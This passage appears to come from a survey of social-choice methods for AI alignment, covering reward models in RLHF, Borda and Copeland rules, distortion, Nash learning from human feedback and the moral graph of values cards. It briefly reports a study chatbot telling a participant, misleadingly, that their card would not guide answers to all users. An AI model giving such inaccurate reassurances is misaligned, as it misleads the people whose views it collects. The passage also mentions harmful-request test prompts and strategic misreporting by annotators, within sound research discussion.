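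Hardness in the worst case didn't stop them from running the rules. In their test, an AI watches five warehouses and can inspect only one at a time, while neglected warehouses drift towards accidents. Each simulated person cares about some of the warehouses, and the researchers multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor. They estimated volumes from 500,000 random policies, and every rule then ran in under ten minutes. The Gini index below measures inequality between people's results, with 0 meaning that everyone does equally well:

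| Rule | Five people, one warehouse each | Ten people, random warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Maximising the total of everyone's results almost ignored one person. But the researchers measured inequality after rescaling each person's results to between 0 and 1, which hides any difference in how much people have at stake.

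They expect to need better algorithms to handle more than thousands of people, states and actions. They also conjecture that no reasonable rule of this type is immune to strategic misreporting, although an AI that infers rewards from behaviour would be hard to fool, since people would have to act on the preferences they were faking.

### How a reward model merges people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it the foundational technique of current AI alignment and reports that all the leading labs use it. Usually, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r that predicts these choices. It normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as the study of Swiss train travellers did,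 so a response is more likely to be picked the further its score exceeds the other's.

Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The language model then learns to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

There is only one set of scores, so if Ana and Chloe disagree, the reward model treats them as a single person who sometimes makes mistakes. In their survey of this research, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that fitting such a model to people who really disagree merges their preferences, whether or not anyone intended it.

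Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe judge every pair of three responses, A, B and C. Two of the three choose A over B, A over C, and B over C. The best-fitting scores are 0.47 for A, 0 for B and −0.47 for C. An imaginary person with these scores would pick A over C 72% of the time and A over B 61% of the time, but 67% of the group chose A in both cases.

The later training can turn this mild preference into near-certainty. If the penalty is the only restriction on the language model, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(β × r), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the three responses start out equally likely, β = 1 gives A a probability of 50%, B 31% and C 19%. With β = 10, A gets 99%.

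### Hidden differences and the Borda count

In the example, the scores rank the responses as a Borda count does, where A gets 4 points, B 3 and C 2. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this always happens if people compare all pairs equally often, there is enough data, and each response can have any score. At the best fit, a response's predicted rate of winning against a random rival equals its actual rate. Because the predicted rate rises with the score, the scores rank the responses by their actual rates, which are 2/3 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/3 for C. Each rate is the response's Borda points divided by the number of comparisons it appears in. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and actual rates to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

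Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who is judging. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For a poorer student, the information may determine whether they can afford college. Mentioning the grant has a high average benefit but a low Borda count, so training makes the chatbot mention it less often.

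A Borda count will still match average utility if people's individual differences vary in the same way for every response. It can fail to match when those differences are concentrated on a few responses, as with the grant. If people always pick the option they prefer, no method can recover average utilities from such comparisons in every case, even with unlimited comparisons. This limit conflicts with CEV's aim of giving strong wishes more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be worse.

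A Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If Chloe pretends that B is her favourite and C her second choice, B rises to 4 points and ties with A, her true last choice. Ana and Ben could respond by pretending to dislike B. CEV uses people's extrapolated wishes directly, so it might avoid false reports, but annotators who know how a company trains its model could misreport their preferences as Chloe does.

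As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of scores for each response instead of one number. They tested this on a dataset in which half the judgements concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness, and the reward model had no labels to distinguish them. On either half alone, one version of their method attributed 77% to 89% of the variation in scores to the responses. On the combined data this fell to 53%, a sign that something hidden was affecting the judgements.

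They then gave reward models pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25% of cases. A model that learned a range of scores for each response, and compared responses by the bottom of their ranges, did so in 13% of cases and was slightly less accurate on ordinary questions. Computing a CEV requires information about where people disagree as well as what they want on average, and a range of scores provides some of that information. But a wide range may also come from one person's inconsistent choices, which Yudkowsky would call muddle or spread rather than a disagreement between people.

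### Copies of the same answer

Language models often produce many versions of one answer, which can change the result of a Borda count. Suppose the model writes two slightly worse versions of B, and Ana, Ben and Chloe all rank them just below B. With five responses, A gets 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 points and B gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so B now wins because of the extra versions.

Halpern and colleagues describe a method by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang for limiting the effect of near-duplicate responses. It weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Responses in a crowded region get small weights, so adding another near-copy changes little. This guarantee depends on how the designers measure closeness, and two responses rated as similar may differ in a way that matters a great deal to the people judging them.

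### Overruling a unanimous preference

A practical reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features of the text rather than setting each response's score independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that scoring from features can violate the Pareto condition, which an unrestricted Borda count satisfies.

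They study the simplest case, in which a score is a weighted sum of known features. Their counterexample works for Ana, Ben and Chloe. Let A have 2 units of one feature and 1 of another, B have 1 of each, and C have neither. Each response also has a near-copy (A′, B′ and C′) with slightly less of the first feature. C′ also has more of the second feature than C, by half the amount it loses of the first.

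Ana and Ben care four times as much about the second feature as the first, so they rank the responses A, A′, B, B′, C′, C. Chloe dislikes the first feature and doesn't care about the second, so she ranks them C′, C, B′, B, A′, A. All three prefer C′ to C.

The reward model nevertheless ranks C′ below C. To fit the many comparisons between the A, B and C pairs, it needs scores of about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. It can produce them with a weight of 0.47 on the first feature and almost nothing on the second. C′ has less of the first feature, so it scores lower. The unanimous comparison between C and C′ has little influence because the two responses are so alike.

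Ge and colleagues prove that the same failure can occur with a wide class of training objectives, including nearly all the convenient convex ones. These objectives can also fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires a rule to return an available ranking if it agrees with the majority on every pair. In this example, the majority's ranking is Ana and Ben's, and the reward model could have produced it. Halpern and colleagues report that *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) extends the Pareto failure to richer reward models.

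Unanimity is rare among annotators, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and don't show that current chatbots behave badly. The failure is more worrying for CEV, because a wish everyone shares, such as not being turned into paperclips, is the clearest instruction it could receive.

They also offer a rule that satisfies both conditions, with the daunting name of leximax Copeland subject to PO:

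1. Count how many other responses each one beats by a majority. This is its Copeland score.

2. Consider only the rankings that some set of feature weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.

3. Put first the response with the highest Copeland score that can come first in such a ranking. Fill second place in the same way, and continue to the end.

A computer can do this in a reasonable time by solving a series of small linear programs, using only the majority's choice on each pair and a list of unanimous preferences. The explicit protection for unanimity is necessary because Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule of this kind that uses only majority choices sometimes violates the Pareto condition. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives a practical algorithm that violates the two conditions less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model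 does. How to extend it to non-linear reward models is still an open question.

Only one of the two conditions suits CEV. The other, majority consistency, requires the AI to side with Ana and Ben over Chloe however strongly she objects, which conflicts with Yudkowsky's example of a muddled 60% losing to a determined 10%.

### How much average welfare a vote can lose

Axioms show whether a rule can go wrong, but not how badly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by dividing the highest average utility any policy could achieve by the average utility a training method delivers. The worst case of this ratio is the method's distortion. A distortion of 5 means people might get only a fifth of the highest achievable average utility.

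They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, a common scale that already settles some comparisons between people. They also assume that people choose imperfectly, each according to their own Bradley–Terry formula, in which β describes how reliably people pick what they prefer. At β = 10, someone who values one response 0.1 more than another picks it 73% of the time, and someone with a gap of 1 picks it practically always. Because people err less often when their preferences are stronger, their comparisons carry some information about preference strength.

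They don't carry enough. Suppose that just under 5% of people value response X at 1 and every other response at 0. The rest value X at 0 and every other response at 0.01. At β = 10, X wins half its comparisons, because a small group nearly always picks it and a large group leans very slightly the other way. All the other comparisons are even too. X has five times the average utility of any other response, but if each person makes only one comparison, the data can't distinguish it from the rest. With many responses to choose from, no method can do better than a distortion of

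(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 5 when β = 10. For large β, the results are roughly as follows:

| Method | No limit on changing the model | Model must stay near its original behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | between β and β²/4 | can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning from human feedback | β/2 | β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | β/2 | β/2 |

The exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the data and the model. For example, nearly all comparisons might involve a popular response, c, which the original model almost never produces. That leaves a choice between a, which most people like a little, and b, which a tiny minority loves. That minority can make b win against c slightly more often than a does. RLHF then scores b above a and, because it can't move the model to c, moves it to b. The right answer was a, but the data contain few direct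 comparisons of a and b.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, responds to this result with a closer analysis of RLHF when training caps the rewards. Its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". The paper focuses on the same mismatch between the responses that people compared and those that the model would have produced before training. Engineers can reduce this mismatch by collecting comparisons of the model's own responses, whereas the β/2 limit applies to any method with the same data.

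### Replacing the reward model with a game

Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use a reward model. It searches for a policy whose responses win at least half their comparisons against those of any other policy, which is the equilibrium of a game between two copies of the AI. With a fixed list of responses and no limit on how far training can change the model, the result matches that of maximal lotteries, a voting rule that may choose at random. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, all by the same margin, the policy gives each of the three responses a one-third chance. A reward model can't represent this cycle because its scores always put the responses in order.

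The method is close to ideal by the standard of worst-case average welfare, but that standard does little to protect minorities. When one response beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. A wins with Ana, Ben and Chloe, and would still win if 51% of people preferred it and 49% hated it. The rule chooses at random only when majorities contradict one another, so Chloe's preferred response doesn't get a chance in proportion to her share of the vote, as it would in Bostrom's imagined lottery.

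### Preferences people have, over options they are shown

The theorems would also hold for extrapolated preferences, because they don't depend on where a ranking comes from. Policy aggregation also chooses the right kind of object for CEV, a complete policy, and its algorithms run. But no one has the input it needs, which is every person's reward for every combination of state and action. A description of the world detailed enough to contain humanity's possible futures would also have vastly more states than the thousands that Alamdari and colleagues can handle.

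Preference training works at the scale of real products because it requires much less. People judge pairs of responses that a model has already written, so they can't vote for an answer it never writes. Halpern and colleagues add that the reward model must generalise from a small group of annotators to all users, as well as to new prompts and responses. The judgements are also quick and uncorrected. A wealthy student who understood what the Pell Grant meant to others might want the chatbot to mention it, and extrapolation is supposed to capture this sort of change. A different voting rule could give poorer students more influence, but it couldn't make the wealthy student's vote better informed.

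If comparisons split evenly between two responses, people may be indifferent or bitterly divided, and one comparison per person can't show which. The distinction matters for CEV, which should be free to choose if people are indifferent but hold back if they are divided. Halpern and colleagues describe recent results in which two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, if those preferences have a simple linear structure. The time people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

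Other researchers try to preserve disagreement in the finished model. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) review 70 works in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* and distinguish models that present the range of views people hold, models that follow a perspective the user specifies, and models that give each answer as often as the population does. They accept that merging can still be useful when a system has to choose an action.

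## The moral graph: merging values by judgements of which is wiser

When someone picks one chatbot answer over another, the choice doesn't reveal their reasons or whether a good argument would change their mind. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) try to collect this information by asking people what matters to them in a situation, and then which of two such concerns is wiser. The answers form a network called a moral graph, which ranks the concerns an AI should follow. OpenAI funded the work through a grant to the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group.

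### From an opinion to a values card

Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for more than practical reasons. For example, someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend needs it to be open and hopes it will suit an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion is a value.

A values card has a title, a short summary and a list of what a person pays attention to when choosing by that value. The list shows differences that a single word would hide. For example, three people who value honesty might each have a different card, one about how strong the evidence for a claim is, one about whether the listener could misunderstand, and one about whether the words feel true to the speaker.

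A chatbot based on GPT-4 writes the cards by interviewing people. In the trial, participants chose one of three questions and said what ChatGPT should consider when answering it. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January had used. If a participant replied with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what good the rule protected, when the participant had faced a similar choice, or whom they admired for choosing well.

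One participant first said that abortion was murder. Asked for a personal story, they recalled a time when they thought they were pregnant and would have had an abortion, and described how their faith had matured since. The chatbot wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", which tells ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant accepted it for fellow Christians only, because encouraging anyone else in a false religion would violate their own. The chatbot replied that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". This was misleading. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report on the trial, gives the goal as one model that works for everyone, and the card does not include the participant's condition.

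### What makes one card wiser than another

A person considers card Y wiser than card X in some context if they no longer need X there once they have learned to choose by Y. Y might clarify what was important about X, or balance X against another concern. A mere change of interest doesn't count. In the parenting case, participants saw no gain in wisdom between "igniting curiosity" and "fostering a healthy family environment", because these aim at different goods.

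To collect these judgements, GPT-4 picks pairs of related cards and writes a story for each pair about someone who moves from one card's value to the other's. In one, a narrator who relies on discipline ends up exhausted, then talks about astronomy with a friend and happily spends hours reading about it. Each participant sees three stories, each with its two cards, and says whether the narrator became wiser.

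If most of them agree, the graph gets a link from the first card to the second for that context. According to the October 2023 report, a link fails if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way, or if the answers are too scattered. Only 2 of the 71 candidate links with enough votes failed because people disagreed about direction. The finished graph had 85 cards and 100 links.

### Ranking a small graph

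PageRank, an algorithm invented to rank web pages, then scores the cards in each context. Imagine a reader who starts at a random card. At each step there is usually an 85% chance that the reader follows a link to a wiser card, and otherwise the reader jumps to a random card. A reader who reaches a card with no outgoing links always jumps. A card's score is the share of time the reader spends there:

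score of Y = b + 0.85 × the sum of (score of X ÷ number of links leaving X),

where the sum covers every card X with a link to Y, and b is the same for all cards.

Suppose a parent asks how to motivate a child, and there are four cards: Discipline, Rewards, Curiosity and Purpose. Participants have approved links from Discipline to Curiosity, from Rewards to Curiosity, and from Curiosity to Purpose. Only the first link comes from the trial.

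1. No links lead to Discipline or Rewards, so each scores b.

2. Curiosity scores b + 0.85 × (b + b) = 2.7b.

3. Purpose scores b + 0.85 × 2.7b, or about 3.3b.

4. The four scores must add up to 1, so b is about 0.125.

| Card | Links leading to it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline | 0 | 0.13 |
| Rewards | 0 | 0.13 |
| Curiosity | 2 | 0.34 |
| Purpose | 1 | 0.41 |

Curiosity would win a count of links, but Purpose wins under PageRank because its one link comes from a highly rated card. Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the original 2023 proposal, defends this kind of indirect vote. If Alice thinks Betty's card is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks Carla's is wiser than hers, then Alice has in a sense endorsed Carla's card by trusting Betty's judgement. The proposal includes a setting for how far to follow such chains, since Alice may never have seen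 Carla's card and might not like it.

A more serious fault is that the ranking can place a card above others that participants judged wiser. Suppose participants also approve a link from Curiosity to a fifth card, Play. Curiosity now divides its influence between two cards, so Purpose and Play score 0.24 each and Curiosity scores 0.30. Curiosity wins, and would still win if participants had unanimously judged Purpose and Play wiser. Changing the 85% to any other probability doesn't help. One fix would be to consider only cards with no link to a wiser one, and use PageRank to choose among them.

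PageRank also ranks cards that have no link between them. If two cards are unlinked because people disagreed about which was wiser, the one with more support from elsewhere in the graph still ranks higher. Klingefjord and colleagues want the AI to use its discretion in such cases, which is close to CEV's approach, but to do so the AI would have to ignore part of the ranking.

### Five hundred Americans

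The trial recruited 500 people to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a values card. In the follow-up survey, they responded as follows:

| Response | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Felt well represented | 89.1% |
| Thought their card had a fair position in the graph | 89% |
| Gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
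| Said the process clarified their thinking | 71% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

For comparison, the researchers ran two consultations on Pol.is, a website where people submit comments and vote on one another's. Each had 300 participants, also chosen to represent the United States. One repeated a study in which the AI company Anthropic asked the public to help write rules for a chatbot, and the other used the abortion question. The moral graph got better ratings on every relevant survey question.

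These ratings are good evidence that people enjoyed the process and recognised themselves in their cards. The comparison is less informative about the merging rule, because a personal interview differs from a page of comments in many other ways. For example, people may simply like being asked about their reasons.

The 89% figure for fairness is also limited, because participants judged only the position of their own card, not the whole graph. They saw their card with one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. They also hadn't used an AI trained on the graph, and the Institute expects satisfaction to fall once the graph has consequences that some people dislike.

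Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the method could find expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance. GPT-4 identified 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. These conversations produced 20 cards, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of them, or about 13 conversations. As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this card rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one card on one question.

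### Extrapolation by present-day judgement

In CEV, an AI works out what Ana would value after more thought. In the moral graph, Ana supplies a card and other people judge which cards would improve on it. Nobody calculates extrapolated values v₁, …, vₙ for a separate rule F to merge. Extrapolation and merging happen together, as they partly do in Yudkowsky's idea of people who "had grown up farther together". Ku's program would instead simulate each person's possible continuations, which no one can do yet.

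Klingefjord and colleagues present their method as an alternative to CEV, which they say treats people as black boxes whose wishes an AI infers from their behaviour. This description doesn't fit Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal very well, since he imagines a detailed model of each mind. They argue more convincingly that anyone can read the cards, trace a winning card back to the participants who supplied it, and object to a particular link.

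The links capture only part of what Yudkowsky meant by extrapolation. The stories give reasons to value something differently, but not facts. A participant can approve the move from discipline to curiosity without learning whether curious children do better at school. If both sides of a dispute share a factual mistake, the graph will preserve it.

The method also goes only as far as people can follow the reasoning, which limits what Yudkowsky called distance. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent AI could extend the graph by proposing new cards and links for people to check. The Institute's 2023 report lists three conditions for this to work. The AI must not be able to produce convincing arguments for arbitrary changes, people must be able to follow the reasoning, and a long series of sound steps must not lead to a biased or bizarre result. The last condition looks especially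 hard to test because the survey asked people about cards one step from their own. Someone might accept each of twenty small changes and still be horrified by the final card.

### Who decides what is wise?

Only a small share of the trial's participants judged each link. Five hundred people judging three stories each would produce 1,500 judgements, or at most 15 per link on average. If 11 of 15 people approve a link, the wider population could still be evenly split. The software also chose stories related to each participant's own card, so the people who judged a link had similar concerns and were not a cross-section of Americans.

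A reader of the original proposal argued that large public processes don't reliably produce wisdom, and would rather rely on wise elders. This would require a way to identify the elders, which the moral graph was meant to make unnecessary. But the objection is partly right, because participants can pass on a minority's insight only if they recognise it as one, and a society confident in its prejudices may judge a better value to be a step backwards.

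GPT-4's influence on the result is more troubling. It interviews people, writes and merges the cards, picks which ones to compare and writes the stories. It is also prompted to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants, and say they don't know by how much.

Other experiments suggest that the effect could be large. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five influenced people's answers even when it came without an argument. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral judgements with a chatbot instructed to make those judgements stricter or more lenient, and the changes lasted. Those chatbots were advising people or trying to persuade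 them, whereas participants in the moral graph read a story and make a judgement. Still, a participant who reads about the joys of astronomy has heard only one side. A useful test would show half the participants an equally appealing story in which someone moves from curiosity to discipline.

What people value in themselves can also differ from what they want from an AI. Participants in the interviews are asked which values they would use in replying, and Klingefjord and colleagues grant that the best values for a chatbot may be different, for example in therapy. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) discusses evidence that people don't always judge humans and AI systems alike.

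### Cycles and real conflicts

The Institute expected real conflicts of interest to produce cycles in the graph. If groups vote for whatever helps their own side, the links might lead from card X to Y, from Y to Z, and back to X. The trial produced only one small cycle, and the researchers left its links out of the ranking.

This is weak evidence that the participants' values fit together. The graph links fewer than 3% of possible pairs of cards, and 100 links placed at random among 85 cards would form only about one cycle of three or four cards. Accidental cycles are more likely in the real graph because its links are concentrated among similar cards, but less likely because the links are divided among contexts. The small number of disputes over which of two cards is wiser is better evidence of agreement, although the one-sided stories may have reduced that number.

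Cycles are also an unreliable sign of conflict. Three people with sincere but different views of wisdom can produce a cycle, as in majority voting, and a large, united majority can vote for its own interests without producing one. For conflicts the graph can't settle, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest separate personalised models or another method such as voting. Where everyone shares one future, CEV would still need one of the other merging rules.

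The interviews may also hide conflict before anyone votes. The 2023 proposal doesn't count "white supremacy" as a value, so the chatbot looks for a more sympathetic motive behind it, such as protecting one's community. Like Cederborg's filter, this keeps some hostile wishes out of the merger. But it can drop a condition that a participant considers essential, as it did with "Religious Adherence", and it can hide the conflict between two people who want to protect their communities from each other.

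Republicans and Democrats in the trial agreed on values for answering the girl's question while still disagreeing about abortion. Such agreement is useful for a chatbot that gives advice, but an AI that had to decide whether abortion should be legal would get little help from a card about respecting someone's faith and conscience.

Another result from the trial adds to this doubt. When participants chose cards that would be wise to apply to their question, they picked 38.2% of the cards written for that question and 38.3% of those written for the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards generalise well. But if a card suits an abortion, a homework dispute and a question about weapons equally well, it may be too mild to settle any of them. Ana, Ben and Chloe could all agree that listening is wiser than giving orders, while Ana and Ben still wanted future A and Chloe wanted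 C. The graph also doesn't record how much each of them stands to lose.

### Full-stack alignment and later work

The Meaning Alignment Institute announced a broader research programme in July 2025, in *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*. The main paper, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), followed in December and argues that aligning AI systems with their users isn't enough if companies, markets and governments still pull those systems towards other goals. For example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes time spent on a website, then daily user numbers, then quarterly revenue.

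Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which include a view of what counts as a value without specifying which values are right. A model might require that a value be part of living well, come from real experience or practice, stay useful from several points of view, or improve on an earlier value. The moral graph is their main worked example, and its links between cards are a version of the last requirement. They argue that a plain list of preferences doesn't show the difference between a considered change of mind and the effects of addiction or manipulation.

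The paper proposes new uses for the moral graph but doesn't change how it ranks cards. AI representatives might use a moral graph to negotiate for citizens when decisions happen too fast for a vote. In a related proposal, AI intermediaries would pay companies according to how much the companies improved customers' lives by the customers' own standards. Edelman and colleagues leave open whether the elicitation process works for larger and more diverse populations, and what formal guarantees it could offer. They also report that 89% of participants found both the process and its output fair, but the survey measured something narrower than that.

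In 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned a follow-up that would have covered 100 situations instead of three, included participants from around the world, and tested whether people preferred a model trained on the results. The posts listed on its site in April 2026 include no second trial of this kind. The Institute did release a small language model, *WiseLLama-8B*, but trained it on artificial conversations about values. In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to have paid evaluators assess a model trained on synthetic data, but the project's final report gives no results.

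## Is formal work on this step rare?

The moral graph, Nash bargaining and Harsanyi's weighted sum are all precise ways to merge what many people want. Yet one group of researchers says that almost no such methods exist. In 2025 Abia and colleagues wrote that "only one value system aggregation method has been proposed", meaning the ℓp-regression of Lera-Leri and colleagues. In a shorter version of the paper in *Finding Our Moral Values*, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) call it the only published algorithm. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the claim in March 2026, saying it was true to the best of their knowledge, and then added their own method.

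The claim that formal work on this step is rare is nearly right about one narrow kind of method, but wrong about merging preferences in general. It is closer to right about extrapolated values, though it was not made with them in mind.

### Why a value system is more than a ranking

Abia and colleagues describe three steps: identifying which values matter in a context, estimating each person's value system, and aggregating those systems. They report that researchers have done a good deal of work on the first two steps and very little on the third.

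The paper's main example is participatory budgeting. About 6.5% of Parisians took part in the city's 2023 process, and studies suggest that participants in such schemes are usually wealthier than average. A merged value system could stand in for residents who didn't vote. The paper cites an earlier study in which a budget based on both votes and society's values largely satisfied participants and non-participants.

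Abia Alonso and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary voting rules are unsuitable for merging values. First, voting rules treat each option as a single unit, but a value applies to many actions, and people may disagree about how it judges each one. Second, voting theorists concentrate on general axioms such as independence of irrelevant alternatives, whereas someone merging value systems cares more about ethical properties and the decision at hand. The first reason is convincing, but the second is weaker because general axioms matter here too, as the ℓp model's violation of the Pareto condition showed.

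The 2025 paper classifies possible methods by four choices:

| Choice | Alternatives | ℓp-regression |
|---|---|---|
| What values mean | Each person's own judgements, or one shared set | Each person's own |
| Ethical principle | Favour the majority, protect outliers, or something between | Any, by changing p |
| Purpose | General, or tailored to one kind of decision | General |
| Procedure | Calculation, discussion, or a mixture | Calculation |

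People who discuss a dispute may still disagree about what to do but come to agree on what the terms mean, so that only their rankings need to be merged by calculation. However, groups can suppress dissent or drift towards extremes, and the same people may reach a different result on another day. The Delphi method, which Abia and colleagues give as an example of combining discussion with calculation, collects experts' opinions anonymously, circulates a summary, and repeats the process over several rounds.

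The classification also weakens the claim that such work is rare. If everyone shares one set of judgements, only the rankings of values differ, and Abia and colleagues accept that a standard method such as the Kemeny rule can merge complete rankings. John Kemeny published that rule in 1959, and it minimises the plain total of distances between rankings, as one of the two versions of Ku's rule does. The claim is therefore plausible only for methods that merge what values mean as well as how people rank them.

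### An earlier model that merged meanings

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, describe a model first presented at a workshop in 2019, three years before ℓp-regression. In the model, the world is a set of states, and actions lead from one state to another. For each person and each value, a number from −1 to 1 records how much the person prefers one state to another with respect to that value. Someone who values gender equality would give a positive number to a change that brought equal pay. Two people can give different numbers for the same value, so the model allows them to interpret that value differently.

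There are two routes from these numbers to a single preference for the group. One merges each person's values first and then merges the people. The other merges the people on each value first and then merges the values. If every step is a plain average, both routes give the same answer. Sierra and colleagues warn that in general the order matters, and a small example shows how much. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe judge a proposed change as follows:

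| | Security | Privacy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Ben | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chloe | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Suppose the group averages across values but takes the median across people. Merging values first gives the three people scores of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.4. The median is 0.1, so the group favours the change. Merging people first gives −0.4 for both security and privacy, so the group opposes it.

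This model is a borderline case of a value system aggregation method. Averaging people's numbers for one value is exactly what ℓp-regression does to judgements when p = 2 and everyone has equal weight. Abia and colleagues cite the 2019 version, but only for its definition of a value system. However, the model has no separate numbers for how important each value is. Sierra and colleagues say that societies and individuals order their values, but their formulas do not merge those orderings, and the plain average treats all values as equally important.

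The averages are also only an illustration. The paper leaves the choice of merging functions to future work, and its experiment doesn't merge anyone's values. Two players repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The researchers compare three tax rules by how well they fit one player's idea of equality. If that player simply wants equal winnings, a graduated tax fits best, except when both players choose their moves at random and no rule stands out.

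The paper closes with the question of which merging function would give a group the highest measured alignment with its norms. Taken literally, the question has a useless answer, because a function that returned the strongest possible approval for every change, whatever people thought, would get a perfect score. Choosing a merging function therefore requires a standard other than the score it produces.

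*Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) uses the same two averages, one across values and one across people. So at least two models merged people's interpretations of values before 2025, but ℓp-regression was the only one of the three that also merged their rankings. On the strict definition, the claim was defensible when Abia and colleagues made it.

Formal work on this step is no longer rare. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn a shared meaning for each value and a separate weighting for each group of people. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues merge both judgements and weights within each group. They say their limits on disagreement implement minimal decision divergence, the proposal to compare value systems by the actions they recommend. This seems doubtful, because the limits apply to the numbers in a value system rather than its recommendations, and a tiny change in the numbers can reverse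 the choice between two actions that score almost the same. Abia Alonso presented a method based directly on minimal decision divergence in a talk in December 2024, though the 2025 paper still lists the principle as future work.

### The same problem under other names

If any formal rule for merging people's preferences counts, the literature is very large. It includes Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, all of voting theory, policy aggregation, and the reward models that companies use to train chatbots. Even specialists in computational models of values disagree about how much research their field has produced. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) describe "a growing body of research" that includes merging individual values into group values. Osman also worked on the 2021 model.

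Differences in vocabulary explain part of this disagreement. Baum and Slavkovik distinguish three kinds of aggregation, which they illustrate with a system that must decide whether to remove the photograph known as "Napalm Girl" from a social network:

- **Value aggregation** combines the considerations that bear on one option, such as the child's dignity and the photograph's historical importance.
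- **Uncertainty aggregation** combines evaluations when the system doesn't know the facts, such as who will see the post, or doesn't know which moral theory is right.
- **Social aggregation** combines the judgements of different people about what the system should do.

In these terms, Bostrom's parliament of moral theories is uncertainty aggregation, and Yudkowsky's parliament of people is social aggregation. Baum and Slavkovik's formula for uncertainty multiplies each theory's verdict by the theory's probability and adds the results, the same arithmetic as a weighted sum of people's utilities. Someone searching for "value system aggregation" would find neither.

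The ℓp model doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. It is social aggregation in the broad sense because it combines different people's views. But Baum and Slavkovik formally define a social rule as one that takes rankings of options and returns the chosen options, while the ℓp model takes and returns tables of numbers.

Definitions of "value aggregation" can also be incompatible. Baum and Slavkovik require that adding a neutral consideration never change an option's overall value. A plain average fails this test, because if an option scores 0.8 for security, adding a score of 0 for privacy, which it doesn't affect, lowers the average to 0.4. By Baum and Slavkovik's definition, the formula that Sierra and colleagues use to merge values isn't value aggregation.

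The reference lists of the two 2025 papers show how separate these discussions are, since each omits the work most closely related to the other. Baum and Slavkovik name seven works that treat moral decisions by machines as a problem of social aggregation. Abia and colleagues cite none of the seven, and Baum and Slavkovik do not cite ℓp-regression. The papers share some background, as both cite Arrow and a recent call for social choice theory to guide AI alignment.

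### Rules for extrapolated values

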